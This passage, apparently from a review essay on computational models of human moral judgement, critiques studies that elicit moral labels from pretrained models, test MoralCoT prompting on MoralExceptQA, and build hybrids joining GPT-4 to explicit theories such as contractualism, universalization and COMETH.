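The sparse autoencoder features were mostly misleading, because many that seemed to detect moral content responded mainly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. This is a serious problem for any study that finds its moral features with prompts containing such a word. It affects the work on moral foundations less, since Yu and colleagues used descriptions of behaviour and compared them with breaches of convention.

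Liga and colleagues also found a single direction in each model that changed moral judgements, other judgements of conduct, and descriptions of things. This may be the closest result so far to the simple representation that Wentworth predicted in 2020. But the direction seems to represent something like "better or worse by whatever standard applies", which is much less than what people value.

### Moral verdicts without human labels

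If pretraining already gives a model a concept of right and wrong, researchers should be able to get accurate moral verdicts from it without showing it any human verdicts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested this on two Llama models, a Mistral model and an OLMo model, all of which had only been pretrained.

Internal Coherence Maximization searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels that fit together. It starts by labelling a few claims at random, then proposes new labels and changes to old ones. It scores each set of labels by how well the model can predict every label from all the others. Suppose that, given the other labelled claims, the model assigns a 90% probability to "true" for the claim that it's rude to ignore a friend's greeting. Labelling the claim "true" adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the score, and labelling it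 "false" adds ln 0.1 = −2.30, so "true" scores higher. The method also rules out contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. It usually keeps only changes that improve the score, but sometimes accepts a worse one so that the search doesn't get stuck.

On about 2,000 claims from the Norm Bank, the resulting labels matched human labels at least 81% of the time in all four models. They were more accurate than answers from the chat versions of the same models, even when the chat versions were given many labelled examples. Fine-tuning a model on its own labels worked about as well as fine-tuning it on human labels.

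This supports the idea that Delphi's base model already had much of what Delphi needed. But the Norm Bank and ETHICS were both public before developers trained these four models, so the training data may have included some of the human answers. Coherent labels also may not express a moral concept, because any distinction that runs consistently through the claims could score well. The method works only if the intended distinction is prominent in the model.

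Accuracy varied between the sections of ETHICS. For the Llama model with 8 billion weights, the method raised it from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality and from about 58% to 80% on duties and justice, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarianism. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the last result to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. In their example from that section, however, a child plays hide-and-seek and either giggles throughout or gets tired enough to take a nap, and the model must choose the more pleasant outcome. This doesn't require weighing consequences for different people, so a low score on such questions shows little about whether a model can weigh one person's life against five.

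### From topics to processes

The directions for harm and loyalty concern what a case is about. Dual-process theories of human judgement contrast two ways of getting from the facts of a case to a verdict, rule-following and outcome-weighing. Either process could deal with either topic. For example, someone might condemn a betrayal because it breaks a rule or because of the damage it does. In the formula v = g(r(x), o(x)), the topic is part of the description x, while r and o are the two processes. Finding a direction for harm therefore doesn't show whether the network computes r and o separately.

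The pairs that Liga's group used can't distinguish the two processes either. Mocking a crying child breaks a rule and also makes the child feel worse, so both processes would give the same verdict. A test would need cases that vary rule-breaking and outcomes independently. For example, a nurse could follow or ignore a hospital rule, and either choice could lead to one patient recovering or five.

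Researchers could then use the copying method to find two sets of heads, one that carries the effect of the rule and one that carries the effect of the number of patients. The next step would be to remove each set and test the model on new cases about other topics, such as promises and property. It is important to use new cases, because Liga and colleagues found that components look more specific than they are when researchers test them on the examples used to select them. With invented numbers on a 100-point scale of acceptability, the results might look like this:

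| | Effect of breaking the rule | Effect of helping five people instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | −30 | +20 |
| Two processes, rule heads removed | −5 | +19 |
| Two processes, outcome heads removed | −29 | +4 |
| One process, either set removed | −15 | +10 |

A result like the two middle rows could have a simpler explanation. The first set of heads might only detect whether the nurse broke a rule, and the second only the number of patients, with a single process combining the two facts later. To test this, researchers would also have to remove each set and ask the model whether the nurse followed the rule and how many patients recovered. If it could no longer answer, the removed heads were probably supplying facts to the judgement rather than weighing them.

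## Joining a language model to an explicit moral theory

Researchers can also build separate moral processes around a language model. In these hybrids, the language model extracts information from the story, and an explicit moral theory helps turn that information into a verdict. Delphi's developers did something similar when they added a philosopher's rules to a network trained on verdicts. Other hybrids use a theory from psychology, usually a contractualist one, in which an act is acceptable if the people affected would agree to it.

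### Cases about breaking rules

Several of these hybrids use MoralExceptQA, the collection that includes the diabetic customer and the cannonballing child. Jin and colleagues assembled its 148 vignettes from studies of three rules. Of these, 66 are about cutting in line, 54 about damaging a neighbour's property and 28 about the summer camp's pool.

In the property stories, a stranger offers a man named Hank between $100 and $1 million to do something to his neighbour's property without permission, such as painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. In some versions, the stranger instead threatens to kill Hank's son unless Hank does it. Only 3% of people accepted Hank breaking all the neighbour's windows for $100, but 87% accepted him painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son.

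Within each set, the stories differ in a few facts, mainly whether the act defeats the purpose of the rule, who gains or loses, and by how much. In one pool story, the camp bans cannonballing because the splashes ruin the children's art, and a very small girl makes a big splash but no noise. Only 32% of people said she could jump. Because the stories in a set share most of their wording but get different verdicts, a model can't do well just by recognising the topic.

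### Questions that help one model and hurt another

Jin and colleagues first put the theory into the prompt. Their method, MoralCoT, asks the language model a series of questions about the purpose of the rule, whether the act defeats that purpose, and who would gain or lose. Each answer becomes part of the next prompt. The last question asks whether, taking all this into account, it is OK to break the rule. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps.)

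With InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, these questions raised F1 from 53.9 to 64.5 out of 100. This version of F1 averages the scores for "permissible" and "not permissible", weighted by how common each label is. Without the questions, 98.5% of InstructGPT's errors were cases where it labelled an exception "not permissible" but most people allowed it. With the questions, that share fell to 67%. Nearly all the improvement in F1 came from the queue stories, where it rose from 42 to 62. On the property stories it rose by less than a point.

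However, InstructGPT often answered the intermediate questions incorrectly. It was no better than random guessing at judging whether an act fitted the purpose of the rule (an F1 of 36.6, compared with 41.5 for guessing). The questions may therefore have helped by reminding it that rules have exceptions, rather than by leading it through the theory's reasoning.

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, later tried MoralCoT with GPT-4, and this time F1 fell from 83.2 to 67.0. An automatic form of step-by-step prompting also lowered it, to 77.1, so the contractualist questions can't be the only cause. Kwon and colleagues don't explain the fall. Perhaps GPT-4 already allowed exceptions, so a reminder added little, while a mistake in an early answer could lead to a wrong verdict. Researchers could test this by correcting the intermediate answers by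 hand and seeing whether the final verdicts improve.

The recent survey by van Duijn and colleagues still includes the 2022 gain, but that gain shouldn't be taken as a general result. The evidence from other models is more favourable to prompts with an explicit moral structure. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 test of twelve open models in which such prompts improved both accuracy and coherence.

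### Three ways to divide the work

Kwon and colleagues also built three hybrids in which GPT-4 only supplies values for features of the story, and a separate formula turns those values into a predicted rate of approval. The hybrids differ in how much they draw on psychology.

In the first, GPT-4 reads all the stories in a set and lists the facts that matter most. For the property stories, one of these is whether someone is threatening Hank's son. GPT-4 chooses a format for each fact, such as 0 or 1 for the threat, and then rates the stories one at a time. A linear regression, which is a weighted sum with weights fitted to data, predicts people's approval from these ratings.

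In the second, the features come from psychologists' studies. For the pool case, GPT-4 answers questions such as "Will the kids in the art tent get distracted?" on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and the program converts the answers to numbers from 1 to 4. A regression again learns the weights.

The third uses the same features but replaces the regression with the psychologists' own models where they exist. For queues, it uses a version of Awad and colleagues' model, which links the facts of a case to evaluations and then to a verdict. There was no such model for the pool, so the third hybrid uses a regression there too. For the property stories, the formula is

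p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β·comp))),

where p is the predicted share of people who approve, "offer" is what the stranger pays and "comp" is the cost of reversing the damage. β sets how many times the cost the offer must reach before half of people approve, and γ sets how sharply approval changes around that point. The idea is that the neighbour would agree to the damage if there were enough money to make up for it.

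Suppose γ = 0.1, β = 2, and new windows cost 5, where all values are invented and amounts are in thousands of dollars. If the stranger offers 1, the exponent is −0.1 × (1 − 2 × 5) = 0.9, and p = 1/(1 + e^0.9), or 29%. An offer of 10 gives 50%, and an offer of 100 gives over 99%.

The formula has no obvious place for the threat to Hank's son unless someone assigns a monetary value to his life. Repair costs can also understate the loss because, as Jin and colleagues point out, people may attach sentimental value to their property. Repainting a wall, for example, would not replace a mural painted by the owner's daughter.

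### Better percentages, but not better labels

Kwon and colleagues compared the hybrids with GPT-4 alone, and with the psychologists' models when people supplied the feature values.

| Model | F1 | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4 | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 | 3.92 |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT | 67.0 | 72.1% | 0.37 | 5.46 |
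| First hybrid (GPT-4's features) | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Second hybrid (psychologists' features) | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Third hybrid (psychologists' models) | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Psychologists' models, values from people | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The best hybrids beat the 2022 model by almost 20 points of F1, a result Kwon and colleagues emphasise, but most of that gain comes from using GPT-4. The best hybrids scored 1.2 points higher on F1 than GPT-4 alone and 0.2 points lower on accuracy, while rewording the prompt changed GPT-4's own F1 by about 4 points. So the hybrids were no better than GPT-4 at predicting which side the majority would take.

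They were much better at predicting how many people would approve. GPT-4's average error of 0.29 is worse than the 0.26 of Jin and colleagues' baseline, which answers "no" to every question. (The baseline must have given "no" only a moderate probability, since its cross-entropy is 0.70 and complete certainty would score far worse.) GPT-4's high cross-entropy suggests that it was nearly certain of answers that many people rejected.

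Correcting this kind of overconfidence doesn't require a moral theory. Suppose people approve of four acts at rates of 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and a language model gives the first two a probability of 1 and the others a probability of 0. Each prediction matches the majority's verdict, but the average error is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.25. Replacing every 1 with 0.7 and every 0 with 0.2 cuts the error to 0.1. Choosing 0.7 and 0.2 requires some human verdicts, which the hybrids had and GPT-4 alone did not. A fair comparison would adjust GPT-4's probabilities in this way before measuring its error against theirs.

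The hybrids may also have had an advantage in the test, because their regressions may have been fitted to the same judgements they were tested on. Kwon and colleagues describe fitting the regressions to people's judgements in each study and mention no held-out cases. This matters less for the property formula, which has two adjustable numbers for 54 stories. A regression with ten features on the 28 pool stories would have eleven, so it could fit some of the chance variation in people's answers.

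The hybrids also seem to have been scored on only 126 of the 148 stories. Their accuracies of 83.33%, 84.13% and 88.1% correspond to 105, 106 and 111 correct answers out of 126, and none of these percentages is possible with 148 stories. GPT-4's figures do fit 148. The 22 missing stories may have been easier or harder than the rest, and the differences between the models are so small that a few stories could change their order. Even using people's feature values instead of GPT-4's added only five correct answers.

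The hybrids are easier to interpret than a language model alone. When a language model lists its reasons, nobody knows whether they produced its verdict. In a hybrid, the listed features determine the verdict, so a researcher can change one and calculate the effect. Researchers still can't see how GPT-4 arrives at each feature's value, but they can compare its values with human ratings to find out where a wrong prediction came from.

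### When accurate estimates make worse predictions

Kwon and colleagues used this advantage in a second experiment, on the stories about overfishing. The universalization model compares a world in which nobody uses the new hook with one in which everyone who wants to does. GPT-4 supplied the number of interested people and the resulting welfare, and the model's formula calculated the prediction from them.

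| Model | Mean absolute error | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.44 | 50% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4's values in the universalization model | 0.13 | 100% | 0.92 |
| People's values in the universalization model | 0.06 | 100% | 0.96 |

The hybrid is clearly better at predicting labels here, unlike on MoralExceptQA. The correlation of 0.66 for GPT-4 alone suggests that its answers partly followed people's, although Kwon and colleagues write that it was completely unresponsive to the morally relevant facts. GPT-4 may have responded to the right facts but been much too strict or too lenient overall.

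Kwon and colleagues also gave the hybrid a lot of help by deciding in advance that universalization was the right theory for these stories and telling GPT-4 which quantities to estimate. A person who reads about the lake has to notice unprompted that the question "what if everyone felt free to do it?" is relevant. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how to select the right model automatically, and that most moral situations have no such model.

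GPT-4's estimates of welfare almost exactly matched the values the researchers had built into the story, which stayed level until too many people used the hook. People's estimates began to fall earlier, as the number of users approached the danger point. The theory therefore predicted people's verdicts better when it used their own estimates, even though these were less accurate than GPT-4's. Similarly, in the property stories, people often overestimated the cost of repairs, while GPT-4 came close to the true figures.

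In the formula for Hank, with the same invented values, an offer of 10 for windows that cost 5 gives 50% approval. If people think the windows cost 10, the exponent becomes −0.1 × (10 − 20) = 1, and approval falls to 27%. A hybrid that uses the true price would therefore predict too much approval. Asking GPT-4 to estimate what most people think the windows cost, instead of the true price, might reduce the error.

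Other researchers have used universalization to change what language models do. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), simulated agents share a resource such as a fishery, which collapses if they take too much. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and the resource lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence also included the safe amount, which may have helped the agents more than the idea of universalizing did. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the Llama-2 models and a small Qwen model showed no improvement in the fishery.

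### COMETH: learning which contexts matter

Kwon's second and third hybrids need psychologists to identify the relevant features. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) introduces COMETH, a hybrid that starts from people's verdicts and looks for facts that explain them.

The data cover six actions, each in 50 short scenarios: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying for self-interest. The researchers asked 101 people, mostly French or Spanish, to choose "blame", "neutral" or "support". Each person judged about 50 scenarios, so each scenario has only about 17 verdicts. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. The published percentages correspond to 10 people supporting him, 4 neutral and 3 blaming him.

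COMETH works in four steps:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main action, such as "shoots a stranger", and the program groups scenarios with similar actions.
2. Within each action, the program groups scenarios that divided people in similar ways.
3. The language model lists five descriptive features for each of these groups, avoiding moral terms, and checks which features each scenario has.
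4. The program learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to place a new scenario in a group, and predicts that group's most common verdict.

The second step compares the split of verdicts for a scenario, p, with the average split for a group, q, by computing

Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ),

which is zero when the two are identical. A scenario joins the closest group if the result is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new one. The farmer's verdicts split 18% blame, 24% neutral and 59% support, and his group's average is 8%, 33% and 59%. The result is about 0.06, so he belongs in the group. When two groups become similar enough, the program merges them.

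The paper reports that COMETH matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models on their own. The 30% figure is misleading because it seems to count a failure to answer in the required format as a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, often failed in this way, but Qwen3-Next-80B always gave a valid answer, so its results allow a cleaner comparison.

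| Action | Qwen alone | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% |
| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% |
| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% |
| Lying to support someone | 56–60% | 30–40% |
| Lying for self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% |
| Average | 44–46% | 57–63% |

COMETH gained about 15 points on average, but did worse than Qwen alone on three of the six actions. It learned from human verdicts on the same action, while Qwen received none, so some of the gain may come from learning which verdict is most common. Comparing COMETH with a program that always predicts the most common verdict for each action would show how much of the gain this explains.

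Morlat and colleagues trained the weights on 48 scenarios at a time and tested them on the other two. But the groups and features seem to come from all 50 scenarios, so the test cases had already influenced the model. Some features, such as "Snacks from cafeteria" and "Smartphone after hours" for stealing, are also so specific that they may describe only one or two scenarios. Such features could help the model with the scenarios they came from but be useless for new ones.

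The weights let a reader inspect a prediction. In the euthanasia scenarios, explicit consent moves a scenario toward a group that people support. Inspection can also reveal mistakes. In the farmer scenario, the language model marked "Armed attacker" as present, although the scenario doesn't say that the stranger was armed. The label may refer to the farmer, but then a feature intended to represent self-defence would have the wrong value.

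### Theories written as instructions

A researcher can also describe a theory in words and have the language model carry out every step. Levine and colleagues did this with resource-rational contractualism, the theory that people choose between rules and more laborious ways of working out an agreement. They wrote four prompts:

- a minimal prompt that asks only for a yes or no;
- a rule prompt that tells the model to apply the most obvious rules;
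- a bargaining prompt that tells it to imagine a negotiation between everyone affected;
- a selection prompt that tells it to use a rule if the case is ordinary or the stakes are low, and to imagine a negotiation if the case is unusual and more is at stake.

They tested o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 240 cases about AI assistants. In half of the cases, the rule and the imagined negotiation lead to the same answer. In the other half, breaking a rule benefits everyone. For example, an assistant can save a project by opening one work email in an absent colleague's private archive, and the colleague would then keep her job and share in a $1.2 million bonus pool.

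All four prompts were nearly perfect on the easy half. On the hard half, the rule prompt did badly. The bargaining prompt was nearly perfect there too, but it produced the longest answers in both halves. The selection prompt fell between the rule and bargaining prompts in both accuracy and length, because it used rules for many easy cases and bargaining for many hard ones. The selection prompt helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

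These results don't show how well the theory predicts people's judgements, because the researchers set the correct answers themselves according to what would benefit everyone. The bargaining prompt included instructions to look for that and ignore other ideas about morality, so its high score mainly shows that the models followed instructions. With the minimal prompt, DeepSeek R1's answer was that the assistant shouldn't open the email. Many people might agree, and researchers would need people's verdicts to know which answer a model of human judgement should give.

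A language model writes the imagined negotiation, so the negotiation is no easier to check than other written reasoning. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a more formal version, which treats bargaining as an exchange of competing reasons that a program can evaluate. It follows the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's view that a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it, and it counts only reasons about the interests of the people affected. Such a program could replace the negotiation with an explicit model, much as Kwon's third hybrid replaces GPT-4's verdict with a formula.

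Other researchers start from the role of emotion in moral judgement and have a language model analyse a case both emotionally and cognitively, then combine the two analyses. They report that this improves the model's moral judgements. Removing the emotional step would be a useful test of the theory. If that step plays the role Greene gives to emotion, removing it should worsen predictions much more in cases like the push than in cases like the switch.

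### Giving both kinds of model the same data

Kwon's hybrids and COMETH learned from human verdicts, while the language models they were compared with had only a prompt. To find out what the theory contributes, researchers would have to fine-tune a language model on the same verdicts and compare it with them on held-out cases. No such comparison seems to exist for MoralExceptQA or for COMETH's scenarios.

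*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) comes closest, though it uses different cases. It compares three ways of getting language models to make exceptions to strict policies as people do: describing an ethical framework in the prompt, having the model reason step by step, and fine-tuning it on human judgements. Fine-tuning helped most. For OpenAI's models, 50 examples were enough if they included people's explanations as well as their answers. Gemini models also improved with 303 examples, with or without explanations. The improvement carried over to decisions unlike those in the training examples.

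This weakens the argument that explicit models need less data. A formula with two adjustable numbers needs fewer examples than an untrained network, but a pretrained language model has already learned a great deal. The 50 examples with explanations are about as many as COMETH uses for each action. The comparison is rough, because an explanation contains more information than a verdict and the two studies used different tasks.

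The age of the models also limits the evidence. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and no one seems to have published scores for Kwon's hybrids with a 2026 model. Farid and colleagues tested downloadable models, some of them recent, which scored lower than GPT-4 on MoralExceptQA even in English. Newer models therefore don't automatically do better, but this result is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

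Explicit structure should help most with a rule the model wasn't trained on, but the hybrids haven't been tested on one. Kwon and colleagues fitted a separate model for each rule, so the weights for queues can't be used to predict verdicts about the pool. A stronger design would describe all three sets of cases with the same features: whether the act defeats the rule's purpose, who gains, who loses and how much. Researchers could then fit a hybrid to the queue and property verdicts, fine-tune a language model on the same verdicts, and test both on the pool cases.
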